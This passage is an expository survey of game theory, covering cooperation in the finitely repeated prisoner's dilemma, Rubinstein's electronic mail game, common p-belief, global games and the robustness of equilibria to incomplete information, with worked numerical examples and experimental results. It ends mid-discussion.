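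Column doesn't even need to have any doubt about Row. Kreps and colleagues describe three possible states of the world:

1. Row can only play tit-for-tat.
2. Row is rational, but Column cannot tell this state from state 1.
3. Row is rational and Column knows it, but Row cannot tell this state from state 2.

Suppose state 3 is almost certain. Row is then rational and Column knows it, but Row is not quite sure that Column knows. Row plays tit-for-tat, hoping that Column is deceived, and Column acts deceived because it gets a higher payoff that way than by revealing the truth. A fourth state moves the doubt one step further away. Column knows Row is rational and Row knows that Column knows, but Column isn't sure that Row knows this. The players still cooperate until near the end. The chain can be any length if it stops short of common knowledge, which means that everyone knows Row is rational,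 everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Some computer programs that simulate each other, discussed in a later section, also rely on a small chance of a fixed move at the end of a chain.

### The choice of odd opponent

Kreps and colleagues also considered a more modest doubt than the chance that an opponent plays tit-for-tat. They supposed there was a small chance that a player enjoys mutual cooperation and prefers it to exploiting the other player. Both players still defect in every round if only one player's tastes are in doubt. When both players' tastes are in doubt, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but only if each expects the other to cooperate, so there are also equilibria in which they do not.

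Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed how much the outcome depends on this choice. Suppose there is a tiny probability that a player is committed to some pattern of play and will defect forever if the other player departs from it. In a long enough game, this can sustain any pattern that gives both players more than they would get by always defecting. For example, if Row defects in every third round while Column always cooperates, Row averages 2.33 per round and Column averages 1. A 1 percent chance of a player who insists on this unequal pattern can therefore leave Column with 1 per round, compared with nearly 2 when there is a 1 percent chance of tit-for-tat. With more complicated kinds of irrationality, Fudenberg and Maskin obtain every outcome that patient players could sustain in an endless game.

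Doubt about the length of the game has similar effects. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that if the number of rounds falls very slightly short of common knowledge, cooperation and almost any other outcome that gives each player more than they could secure alone become possible.

Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, objected that Kreps and colleagues had built tit-for-tat into their model and then derived it as a result. They wanted cooperation to emerge from a broad mixture of odd opponents, and they found a class of games in which it does. In these games, both players prefer one outcome to all others. For example, two players might get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, even when the game is repeated.

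Now suppose each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is an automaton that reacts only to the last few moves. The possible automata must include, for each action, one that always chooses it. If the players were stuck on B, one of them could keep choosing A and pass for the automaton that always chooses A. The other would eventually be convinced and choose A too. Aumann and Sorin prove that in a long enough game, every equilibrium without randomisation gives the players a payoff close to 2.

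The result needs the automata to have short memories. A player has to experiment to find out which automaton it faces, and an automaton with a long memory might punish a single experiment for ever. A player who fears this will stay with B. Randomisation also spoils the result, even in the game from the previous section where (Up, Left) pays 1 to each player and everything else pays 0. The theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, because each player's favourite outcome there is to defect while the other cooperates. Tit-for-tat therefore remains an assumption in the result of Kreps and colleagues, and it has to be justified in some other way, such as by its success in Robert Axelrod's tournament between computer programs.

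A few players who always follow fixed strategies can also destroy cooperation. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) study a large population whose members meet a new partner each time and see only a few of that partner's past actions. Earlier theorists had found ways for such a population to cooperate. In one, everyone cooperates to avoid setting off defection that would spread through the population. In another, players are always exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and treat partners differently according to their records. Neither arrangement survives when Heller and Mohlin add a small share of players committed to fixed strategies.

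What replaces them depends on whether defecting gains more against a cooperator or against a defector. If it gains more against a cooperator, players have most reason to defect against partners with good records. A player who always defects is therefore treated better than one who cooperates, and the only equilibrium that survives is for everyone to defect. If defecting gains more against a defector, cooperation can survive when players see at least two past actions. They cooperate with partners with clean records and defect against those with two or more defections, and some also defect after seeing just one.

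In the table at the start of this section, defecting gains a player exactly 1 whether the partner cooperates or defects, a borderline case that Heller and Mohlin set aside. Raising the 3 to 3.01 leaves only defection, while lowering the −1 to −1.01 makes cooperation possible. These results assume that a player's action depends only on the partner's record. Without that restriction, Heller and Mohlin can show only that full cooperation is impossible when the payoff is 3.01, which does not rule out partial cooperation.

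### Cooperation in the laboratory

People who play the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds do not behave as backward induction requires. Friedman and Oprea summarise several experiments in which subjects played many such games against different partners. Most cooperated at first, cooperation began to break down around the fifth round, and it was rare after the eighth. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model of Kreps and colleagues directly and judged that it predicted behaviour well. Russell Cooper and colleagues disagreed in a 1996 study, which Friedman and Oprea also describe. The simplest equilibria of the model predict a sudden collapse in cooperation, but in that study it fell gradually, and some subjects still cooperated in the last round.

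Friedman and Oprea's own experiment varied how quickly players could respond. Students played in pairs for 60-second periods, changing partners after each one. Each player earned 10 for mutual cooperation and either 4 or 8 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector earned either 14 or 18 and the cooperator earned 0. In one version, students could switch at any moment and see the other's choice at once. Another divided the minute into eight rounds, and a third allowed only one choice. The table shows the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation after 12 periods of practice.

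| Defecting alone / mutual defection | Continuous | Eight rounds | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 / 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 / 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 / 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 / 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

In continuous time, the median pair was cooperating within five seconds and continued until a few seconds before the end. When one player defected, the other typically followed about 0.6 seconds later, or 1 percent of the period.

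Radner's reasoning explains this pattern. If *x* is the payoff from defecting alone, *y* the payoff from mutual defection and τ the reaction time as a share of the period, then a player who waits for the other to defect first loses at most (*x* + *y* − 10)τ. In the first row of the table, this is 0.08 points in continuous time and 1 point with eight rounds, out of roughly 10 points for a period of cooperation. In the last row, the losses are 0.16 and 2 points. Friedman and Oprea use a particular class of ε-equilibria to predict cooperation rates of 97, 96, 90 and 87 percent in continuous time, and 59, 47, 0 and 0 percent with eight rounds. The largest error is in the first row with eight rounds, where the prediction is 16 percentage points too low.

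They then ran new sessions with between 2 and 60 rounds per minute. As the theory predicted, cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the rounds became shorter, from close to zero with 2 rounds per minute to close to the continuous level with 60.

This is good evidence that people cooperate more when they have less to lose by waiting for the other to defect, but weaker evidence that they ignore small gains. Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that many other ε-equilibria exist, with different predictions. The model of Kreps and colleagues also predicts less cooperation when *x* or *y* rises, and more when there are more rounds. An experiment that changes only the payoffs and the number of rounds therefore cannot easily distinguish a player who ignores a small gain from one who suspects that the opponent is unusual.

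### The electronic mail game

In these repeated games, a small doubt can help players cooperate where exact reasoning would prevent it. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes a game in which a similar chain of doubt has the opposite effect. The game resembles an older puzzle about two generals who will win if they attack together but can communicate only through messengers the enemy may catch.

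Two players each choose a safe or a risky action, and conditions are good or bad with equal probability. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) uses the following payoffs.

| Bad conditions | Column: Safe | Column: Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Safe | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Row: Risky | −2, 0 | −2, −2 |

| Good conditions | Column: Safe | Column: Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Safe | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
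| Row: Risky | −2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The safe action always yields 0. The risky action gains *M* = 1 if conditions are good and the other player also takes the risk, and otherwise loses *L* = 2. When conditions are good, it is a strict equilibrium for both players to take the risk.

Only Row learns whether conditions are good. If they are, the players' computers automatically exchange messages. Row's computer sends the first, Column's computer confirms it, Row's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message fails to arrive with probability ε, and the exchange stops at the first failure. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses an action. With ε = 0.01, the computers send 100 messages on average when conditions are good.

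If messages never failed, good conditions would be common knowledge, and the players could take the risk together and get 1 each. Rubinstein proved that for any positive ε, however small, they always choose the safe action. The proof, shown below for ε = 0.01, starts from zero messages and works upwards.

- **Row has sent nothing.** Conditions are bad, so Row plays safe.
- **Column has sent nothing.** Either conditions are bad or Row's first message failed. Column gives bad conditions a probability of 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.990. Taking the risk would pay Column at most −1.97.
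- **Row has sent one message.** Either this message failed, or it arrived and Column's confirmation failed. The first possibility has a probability of 1/(2 − ε), or about 0.5025. In that case Column has sent nothing and plays safe. Even if Column were sure to take the risk in the other case, taking the risk would pay Row at most −2 × 0.5025 + 1 × 0.4975, or about −0.51. Row plays safe and gets 0.
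- **Column has sent one message.** Either it failed, in which case Row has sent only one message and plays safe, or it arrived and Row's second message failed. The probabilities are the same as before, so Column plays safe.

The last two steps then repeat for two messages, three messages and every higher number. After 50 messages each, both players know that conditions are good, know that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of levels, but the best either can expect from taking the risk is still −0.51.

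The probability is slightly above one half because a later message can fail only if the earlier one arrived. Making ε smaller brings the probability closer to one half and the payoff closer to −0.5, but never makes the risk worthwhile. Each message is very unlikely to fail, but the exchange ends only when one does. When the players choose, they therefore know that a message has failed and are unsure only which one. That uncertainty stays close to one half however small ε is.

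Given the other player's behaviour one step earlier in the chain, the safe action is better by at least half a unit, so there is no tie here either. But the result requires the possible loss to be at least as large as the gain. If the payoff from taking the risk together were 3 instead of 1, a player whose last message went unconfirmed could expect up to −2 × 0.5025 + 3 × 0.4975, or about 0.49. The players could then take the risk whenever each had sent at least one message. A comparison of this kind also determines what happens when players get noisy readings of the payoffs, the subject of the next section.

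The conclusion holds in many variants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives a version in which good conditions have a probability of 0.49, the gain is 2 and the loss is 4. Taking the risk then brings an expected loss of more than 1 after any number of messages. *Faulty Communication*, a 2001 article by Stephen Morris, extends the result to messages with more realistic timing and to groups of more than two players who do not all meet together. The result may also hold when players choose whether to communicate.

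### What counts as nearly common knowledge

Rubinstein described his players as having "almost common knowledge" because they can reach any finite number of levels of knowledge. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a different standard in the same year. An event is *common p-belief* if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does, and so on without end. When *p* is close to 1, this standard allows a small doubt at each level but requires every level to hold.

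By this standard, the players in the electronic mail game are far from common knowledge. A player will take the risk only if they think the probability that the other will take it too is above two thirds. However many messages the players have exchanged, each thinks the probability that the other received their last message is just under one half. Good conditions are therefore never common *p*-belief for any *p* of two thirds or more.

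Switching off the automatic confirmations solves the problem, so the players do better with less knowledge. Suppose Row's computer sends one message when conditions are good, and Column's computer does not reply. Row takes the risk whenever conditions are good, and Column takes it whenever the message arrives. Row is 99 percent sure that the message arrived and expects a payoff of 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97. If the message arrives, Column knows that Row will take the risk and gets 1. If it does not, Column gives bad conditions a probability of 0.990 and plays safe. This is an equilibrium, and Row's expected payoff approaches 1 smoothly as ε goes to zero. When the message arrives, good conditions are common 0.99-belief, even though Row does not know whether Column knows about them.

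How the messages travel also matters. Dimitri's *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) introduces a mediator, so that neither player learns the conditions before the other does. Both players can then take the risk if messages fail rarely enough, and how rarely depends on the payoffs. In the simplest version, the mediator sends each player a separate message when conditions are good, and each message fails with probability ε. If ε is 0.01, a player who receives a message is 99 percent sure that the other has too, and so expects a payoff of 0.97 from taking the risk. With these payoffs, the arrangement works for any ε below one third.

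These examples show that the problem comes from a particular sequence of messages, in which each player considers two possibilities equally likely at every step. Automatic confirmations produce that sequence, so players who have them still face Rubinstein's induction.

### Players who do not count every message

In *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, Dulleck (2002) keeps the confirmations but makes the players' reasoning less exact. Few people would treat the 57th confirmation differently from the 56th. Dulleck models this as "rough" induction, in which a player cannot carry out every step because some situations look the same.

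Suppose, for example, that both players distinguish none, one and two messages but treat three or more as "many", and take the risk only after sending many. Row's computer has sent at least three messages only if Column's second confirmation arrived. Column has then sent fewer than three only if Row's third message failed, which has a probability of 1 percent, so Row expects 0.97 from taking the risk. If Column has sent many messages, Row must have done so too, so Column expects 1. When conditions are good, both players reach "many" with a probability of about 95 percent, which rises to 100 percent as ε goes to zero.

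The chain of reasoning breaks because Row's doubt no longer concerns only the last message. A player who lumps many situations together gives little weight to the one in which the other player has fallen behind. Dulleck works out how coarse the counting must be and shows that the best equilibrium payoffs then change continuously with ε. Players can also lose count for a while and pay attention again later. But the equilibrium in which everyone always plays safe still exists, so coarse counting makes coordination possible without guaranteeing it.

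Dulleck doesn't claim that these forms of limited reasoning are especially intuitive. He also describes a model by Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson that gives people a reason to stop counting. In this model, sending and noticing messages both take effort, and evolution can favour players who take the risk together once enough messages have arrived.

### Doubts about the other player's rationality

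Rubinstein's proof assumes that the players are rational and that their rationality is common knowledge. Row plays safe after one message because Column is rational, Column does so because Row knows this, and so on, with each step using another level of the assumption. Lederman argues that taking the risk after a few messages can plainly be sensible, so the assumption must be false of the people for whom it is sensible.

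He illustrates this with a model in which ε = 0.1. The chain starts with an irrational Row, who takes the risk after sending one message, with an expected payoff of about −0.58. A rational Column thinks there is a 60 percent chance of facing this Row. After sending one message, Column calculates a 15/19 probability that Row will take the risk, so the expected payoff from taking it is 7/19, or about 0.37. A second Row, who is rational and thinks there is a 60 percent chance of facing that Column, takes the risk after sending two messages. A second rational Column, who is certain of facing this second Row, also takes the risk after sending two.

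Suppose the last two meet. Both are rational, and each is certain that the other is. But Row thinks that Column probably suspects Row of being irrational, and this is enough for both to take the risk. Lederman notes that the doubt can be any number of levels away, much as in the chain of states that Kreps and colleagues described.

The doubt can arise many steps back in the chain, but it cannot be small there. At the earliest point where a rational player takes the risk, that player thinks the probability is slightly more than one half that the other is one step behind, where only an irrational opponent would take it. To reach the required two-thirds probability that the other takes the risk, the player must think it at least one third likely that an opponent at that step is irrational in this way. A 1 percent doubt about rationality therefore changes nothing in the electronic mail game,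 where there is only one decision. It has a large effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because it influences the payoffs of hundreds of later rounds.

Lederman's argument is therefore strongest as a point about logic. For people who already have common knowledge of one another's rationality, the mathematics of the two generals supports the conclusion that they need common knowledge to coordinate. It doesn't support extending that conclusion to people in general, as some textbooks do. A defender of the standard theory could reply that Rubinstein's result always depended on this condition. Lederman would accept that, and conclude that the condition makes models easier to solve but isn't part of what rationality means.

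Lederman also appeals to experiments by Camerer, Kneeland and others on close relatives of the game. When people first play such a game, they choose the risky action fairly often after only a few messages. He says the most popular explanation is that people reason to a limited depth. In these "level-*k*" models, a player at level *k* takes at most *k* steps of reasoning about the other player.

In a simple version, level-0 players take the risk once they have sent one message, and players at each higher level choose a best reply to the level below. A level-1 Row takes the risk only after sending two messages, because after one there is an even chance that Column has received nothing. A level-2 Column, who expects to face that Row, also takes it only after sending two, and a level-3 Row only after sending three. Every two further levels add one message to the requirement, so a level-6 Row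 still takes the risk after sending four, and only a player who reasons through infinitely many levels never takes it.

If most people reason only a few steps ahead, they will take the risk after a few messages, as subjects in the laboratory do. Players who stop counting after three messages would also take the risk, so behaviour on a first attempt fits both explanations. Lederman concedes that the success of level-*k* models is evidence only against common knowledge of rationality, and he leaves open whether people have the other common knowledge that the proof assumes.

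## Noisy readings of the payoffs, 1993 to 2026

In the electronic mail game, a player whose last message went unconfirmed had to weigh a gain against a loss at roughly even odds. Players can face the same comparison without messages if each is slightly wrong about the payoffs. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied such games, which they called *global games* because chance draws the actual game from a larger class and each player observes it with a small error.

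Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, use one of Carlsson and van Damme's examples, in which two players decide whether to invest.

| | Invest | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| Stay out | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

If both players know θ exactly, investing is best whatever the other does when θ is above 1, and staying out is always best when θ is below 0. Between 0 and 1, the game has two equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which both stay out. Both are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone does worse. At θ = 0.4, that player loses 0.4 by leaving the first equilibrium and 0.6 by leaving the second.

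### From two equilibria to one threshold

Now suppose that each player sees only a private reading *x*, which equals θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation ε. Before the readings arrive, every value of θ is equally likely. A player with reading *x* therefore expects θ to be *x* on average, and thinks the other's reading is as likely to be above *x* as below it. Staying out is worth 0, and investing is worth

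*x* − (probability that the other stays out).

With ε = 0.1, the players can reason as follows.

- **Readings below 0.** Investing loses money on average even if the other is certain to invest, so a player with such a reading stays out.
- **Readings just above 0.** A player with a reading of 0.1 thinks there is a 24 percent chance that the other's reading is below 0, in which case the other stays out. Investing is then worth at most 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.14. The same argument rules out investing at every reading below about 0.148.
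- **Readings just above 0.148.** Since the other now stays out at every reading below 0.148, investing is ruled out up to 0.245. Further rounds raise the limit to 0.314, 0.363, 0.399 and 0.426.

The limit keeps rising until it reaches ½. When a player's reading equals the current limit *k*, the other player's reading is below *k* with probability ½, so investing is worth at most *k* − ½, which is negative when *k* is below ½.

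A second chain starts from the highest readings. A player with a reading above 1 invests, so a player with a reading above 0.852 does too, then one above 0.755, and so on down to 0.5. Together, the two chains rule out every strategy except investing if the reading is above 0.5 and staying out if it is below.

The threshold is the same for every positive ε. When θ is 0.4, each player invests with a probability of 16 percent if ε = 0.1, 2.3 percent if ε = 0.05, and practically zero if ε = 0.01. When θ is 0.6, the corresponding probabilities are 84 percent, 97.7 percent, and practically one. If ε = 0, both equilibria exist again at both values of θ. An error that may be too small to measure thus makes each player give up a payoff of 0.4 when θ is 0.4. Smaller errors do make the chain of reasoning longer. Ruling out investment at a reading of 0.4 takes six rounds after the first step when ε is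 0.1 and roughly 40 when it is 0.01.

As in the electronic mail game, many levels of near-certainty still fall short of common knowledge. Morris and Shin give a formula for how small ε must be to produce a given number of levels. If ε is 0.006 and both players have a reading of 0.4, each is at least 99 percent sure that θ is above 0.2, at least 99 percent sure that the other is at least that sure, and so on for ten levels. If it were common knowledge that θ was above 0.2, both could reasonably invest. But a player whose reading is exactly at any cutoff thinks there is an even chance that the other's is below it. There is therefore never common *p*-belief that θ exceeds a given number when *p* is above one half.

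Carlsson and van Damme proved that in games with two players and two actions, as the noise vanishes, repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies leaves the equilibrium that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had called *risk dominant*. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action is better for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. In the investment game, it is staying out below one half and investing above it. The result would be the same if the errors had a different distribution.

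The mechanism also works without uncertainty, because small known differences between neighbours have the same effect as small errors in readings. Morris and Shin describe people spread along a line, each of whom knows everyone's payoffs. A person at location *x* who invests gets *x* − 1 plus the share of neighbours who invest, with closer neighbours counting for more. People below 0 stay out, which makes their neighbours slightly above 0 stay out too, and this chain again continues up to one half. In a variant, investing is never the better choice when half of one's neighbours invest, and on one stretch of the line it is worse than staying out whatever they do. If people pay attention only to sufficiently close neighbours, nobody invests.

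### When everyone also sees the same signal

The result changes if the players share some information. Suppose that, besides the private readings, both players see the same public reading *y*, whose error has standard deviation τ. Each combines the two readings into an estimate of θ and invests if the estimate is above a cutoff κ. Morris and Shin show that an equilibrium cutoff must satisfy

κ = Φ(√γ (κ − *y*)), where γ = (ε²/τ⁴) × (ε² + τ²)/(ε² + 2τ²)

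and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If γ is at most 2π, or about 6.28, the equation has one solution for every *y*, and only one strategy survives elimination. If γ is larger, some public readings allow several equilibria.

For example, if both errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, γ is about 67. When the public reading is 0.5, players invest at almost any estimate above 0 in one equilibrium and stay out at almost any estimate below 1 in another. Each player is confident that the other's estimate is close to 0.5, so each does what they expect the other to do at 0.5.

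There is a single threshold again only if the private readings are much more accurate than the public one. If the public error τ is 0.1, the private error ε must be below about 0.034, or about three times as accurate. If τ is 0.01, ε must be below about 0.00035, or about 28 times as accurate. The outcome therefore depends on which error vanishes first. If the private errors vanish while the public error stays fixed, the threshold returns to one half, but if the public error vanishes first, both equilibria come back.

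Even when the equilibrium is unique, public information can determine what it is. With ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.02, a player who has a private reading of 0.4 and sees a public reading of 0.6 estimates θ at 0.4005, so the public reading barely changes the estimate. But the player now thinks there is a 64 percent chance that the other player's private reading is above 0.4, compared with 50 percent without the public reading. The cutoff for investing falls to about 0.29, so the player invests. If the public reading is 0.4 instead, the cutoff rises to about 0.71, and players with private readings of 0.6 don't invest.

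This effect persists if both errors shrink with ε proportional to τ². The public reading shifts each player's guess about the other's reading by less and less, but the likely difference between the two private readings shrinks at the same rate.

Morris and Shin use this to explain why public announcements sometimes have a larger effect than the information in them seems to justify. They cite Michael Chwe's study of advertising during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. Advertisers pay an unusually high price per viewer for it, and each viewer knows that many others have seen the same advertisement. Chwe found that the companies paying this premium sold products people prefer to buy if others do, such as computers or beer, rather than products like batteries. This evidence is indirect, since Chwe had to judge which products people prefer to buy if others do.

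### More players and more actions

The investment game has the same threshold when a large population plays it. Suppose an investor gets θ − 1 plus the share of others who invest. A player at the threshold considers every share between 0 and 1 equally likely, so the average share is one half, and investing is worthwhile when θ is above one half. Morris and Shin call these beliefs *Laplacian*, after Pierre-Simon Laplace's advice to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely. They point out that a player who starts from such beliefs makes the right choice without a long chain of reasoning.

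In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2003), Frankel, Morris and Pauzner allow any number of players and actions. They assume that a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others, and that the lowest and highest actions are dominant at extreme values of θ. Only one strategy for each player survives as the noise vanishes, but which one may depend on the distribution of the errors. Morris and Shin mention a game with two players and four actions in which this happens. They also mention a model of currency crises in which the result depends on whether one large trader or many small ones have the more accurate information.

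With two actions and two players, a player whose reading is at the threshold believes there is an even chance that the other's reading is above it, however the errors are distributed. With more actions, there are several thresholds close together. The probability that the other player's reading falls between two of them depends on the distribution of the errors, however small the errors are.

Researchers are still testing how far the threshold result extends. *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations* (2025) proves that threshold equilibria exist when agents observe random counts instead of readings on a continuous scale, but leaves open how well the agents coordinate.

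### Making any reasonable action the only one

The choice of noise matters far more in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007). The theorem concerns *rationalizable* actions, which are those left after repeatedly eliminating any action that is not a best reply to any belief about the others' remaining actions. When both players know that θ = 0.4, investing and staying out are both rationalizable.

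The theorem requires finitely many players and actions, and the players' beliefs must come from a model with finitely many possible states. Each action must also be strictly dominant under some conceivable payoffs. Under these conditions, for every rationalizable action, some arbitrarily small change in the player's beliefs makes it the only rationalizable one, and it remains so after any further change that is small enough.

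In one version of the electronic mail game, for example, θ is 0.4 in good conditions and −0.4 in bad ones, and each message is lost with probability one half. Each player, except a first player who learns that θ is −0.4, thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other is one step further back in the chain of messages. If a player at that earlier step stays out, investing at θ = 0.4 is worth at most 0.4 − 2/3, which is negative, so by Rubinstein's induction everyone stays out.

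If −0.4 is replaced with 1.2, the chain starts with a first player who invests whatever the other does. Each later player again thinks the other is one step back with probability two thirds, but players there now invest. Investing at θ = 0.4 is therefore worth at least 0.4 − 1/3, or about 0.07, so everyone invests. After 1,000 messages, the players in both versions have hundreds of levels of knowledge that θ is 0.4, but they still do opposite things because of a value of θ that both players have ruled out.

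The proof generalises this construction. Weinstein and Yildiz first move a little probability to payoffs under which the chosen action is dominant, which breaks any tie in its favour. The action is then the only best reply to some belief about what the opponents will do. They replace those opponents with others who have nearly the same views about payoffs but a further reason to act in the same way. Repeating this step moves the original reason back one level at a time, until it lies beyond any given level.

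Almost all possible beliefs, in a topological sense, therefore leave each player with exactly one rationalizable action. Weinstein and Yildiz warn that cases with several rationalizable actions may still be common in practice. It also follows that any prediction that remains valid under all such small changes must hold for every rationalizable action. A theorist who uses a further principle, such as risk dominance, to choose between the two equilibria at θ = 0.4 therefore cannot defend the choice as robust in this sense.

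### Which beliefs are close

These results depend on what counts as a small change in beliefs. Weinstein and Yildiz treat two players' beliefs as similar if the players nearly agree about the payoffs, about what others believe about the payoffs, and so on through the first *k* levels, where *k* is large. Beyond level *k*, their beliefs may differ completely. Weinstein and Yildiz defend this definition by arguing that a researcher can observe only finitely many levels, and that people have probably not worked out many levels themselves.

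One can object that the doubt in the example is not small. Before any messages arrive, θ has a probability of one half of being −0.4 or 1.2, and this possibility becomes remote only after a long exchange, which rarely happens. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge this. They consider a researcher who assigns some initial probability to each chain and some to θ = 0.4 being common knowledge. A chain has roughly a one in a million chance of running to 20 messages, so if the players agree through that many levels, the researcher should be almost certain that they have common knowledge.

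Weinstein and Yildiz reply that many situations have no such earlier stage. In their view, the players simply have beliefs, and theorists use the initial probabilities only to describe them. This objection has force for two strangers facing an unfamiliar decision, but much less for traders whose beliefs come from seeing the same kind of signal many times and learning how often it misleads.

Another response is to define beliefs as close only if they lead to similar behaviour. Weinstein and Yildiz attribute this approach to Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris, among others. It removes the jump in behaviour by definition, but a researcher who has observed only finitely many levels of beliefs then cannot tell whether two players' beliefs are close.

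Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, criticises the richness condition instead. The condition amounts to dropping every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs, which Penta considers an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings. For instance, if everyone knows that θ cannot exceed 1, the chain of reasoning that makes everyone invest cannot start. *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018) questions the assumptions about how players reason, and argues that several outcomes can survive small changes in beliefs if players may be slightly naive.

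### Equilibria that survive every rare doubt

*The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (Kajii and Morris, 1995) measures doubt about the payoffs by its initial probability. With probability 1 − ε, the payoffs are the intended ones and each player knows their own. With probability ε, the payoffs can be anything, and the players' information can take any form. An equilibrium of the intended game is *robust* if, for small enough ε, every such game has an equilibrium in which the players behave nearly as they do in the original equilibrium.

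A game with two players and two actions each almost always has exactly one robust equilibrium. If the game has two strict equilibria, the robust one is the risk-dominant one. Robustness depends on how confident each player must be about the other's action before acting. In the investment game, a player invests only if she thinks the other will invest with probability at least 1 − θ. Kajii and Morris prove that an equilibrium is robust if these required probabilities add up to less than one across the players. For investing, the sum is 2(1 − θ), which is below one when θ is above one half. For staying out, it is 2θ, which is below one when θ is below one half. So both players staying out is robust at θ = 0.4, and both investing is robust at θ = 0.6.

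This agrees with Carlsson and van Damme. In the example with public readings, a reading of 0.6 can make players invest at θ = 0.4, but with τ = 0.02 that reading is wrong by ten standard deviations. Such an error has almost no initial probability, so Kajii and Morris would not count this case as a small doubt about a game in which θ is 0.4.

With three players, even a game's only equilibrium may fail to be robust. In an example by Kajii and Morris, the players sit in a circle and choose heads, tails or a safe action that always pays ¼. A player who chooses heads or tails wins 1 by differing from the previous player in the circle, loses 1 by matching, and gets 0 if that player is safe. Three players choosing heads or tails cannot all differ from the previous player, and the only equilibrium is for all three to play safe. This equilibrium is strict, because a player who switches to heads or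 tails while the others play safe gets 0 instead of ¼.

Now suppose that, with a tiny probability, player 1 has different payoffs and always chooses heads, and that player 2 sometimes has information that makes this case two-thirds likely. Tails then gives player 2 an expected payoff of at least 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, more than the ¼ from playing safe. If player 3 has information that makes player 2's choice of tails two-thirds likely, player 3 chooses heads. This gives player 1 a reason to choose tails, and so on around the circle. The players' information can be arranged so that the chain reaches every case and nobody ever plays safe, however small the probability that player 1's payoffs differ.

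Small noise in players' information about payoffs can eliminate a strict equilibrium, which Selten's trembles could never do. Kajii and Morris explain that the difference comes from how one player's information can be related to another's. If the players' signals about payoffs were independent, or if the number of possible states had a fixed limit, every strict equilibrium would be robust.

### Noisy signs of what the other is preparing

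Noise can also favour the outcome that is not risk-dominant. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2026) describes a game in which two players each prepare an action, get a noisy view of the other's preparations, and can then change their plans for a penalty. Like the investment game, it has a safe action and a risky one that is better for both players if both take it.

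As the views become accurate and the penalty for changing plans shrinks, a player can prepare the risky action and withdraw if the other does not seem to be joining in. Small trembles are then enough to eliminate the equilibrium in which both play safe. In every remaining equilibrium, the probability that both take the risk approaches one, even when the safe action is risk dominant. The result relies on each player being able to veto the joint action.

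In a global game, the players get a noisy view of the payoffs and must guess what the other will do. Here they instead get a noisy view of the other player's plan. At θ = 0.4, noise about the payoffs leads players to stay out, while noise about the other player's plan could lead them to invest.

### What people do with private and public information

Economists often use global games to study speculative attacks on currencies, a subject Heinemann covers in his lectures, *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*. Traders who expect a devaluation sell the currency, and if enough sell, the central bank may have to devalue even though it would otherwise have kept the exchange rate. When a currency is neither very strong nor very weak, whether an attack succeeds can depend on what traders expect one another to do.

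Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, had subjects play coordination games of this type. They varied the payoffs and whether subjects had common or private information about them. In theory, many different thresholds for taking the risk are possible under common information, but only one under private information.

Behaviour differed only slightly between the two kinds of session. Subjects with common information settled on thresholds that departed from the global-game solution towards the equilibrium with the highest payoffs. In the investment game, this would mean investing at some values of θ below one half. With private information, thresholds were closer to the global-game solution. Changing the payoffs moved the thresholds in the predicted direction, and the point at which subjects coordinated was about as predictable with common information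 as with private information.

The theory thus approximates well where people stop taking the risk. The experiment supports the jump between no noise and a little noise much less. If subjects had followed the chain of eliminations only when their information was private, common information should have made their behaviour harder to predict. The subjects may instead have treated the others' choices as uncertain in both cases, and started from something like Laplacian beliefs.

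Games with identical players can't test this explanation, because a player with Laplacian beliefs then chooses exactly what the global-game solution prescribes. The two choices can differ when the players have different payoffs. Suppose staying out is worth 0 to both players. Row gains 6 if both invest and loses 2 by investing alone, while Column gains 2 and loses 4. To invest, Row needs to be 25 percent sure that Column will invest, and Column needs to be 67 percent sure that Row will. These add up to 92 percent, so by Kajii and Morris's rule both investing is robust, and it is also the outcome that small private errors select. But if Column gives Row an even chance of investing, Column expects to lose 1 by investing and stays out.

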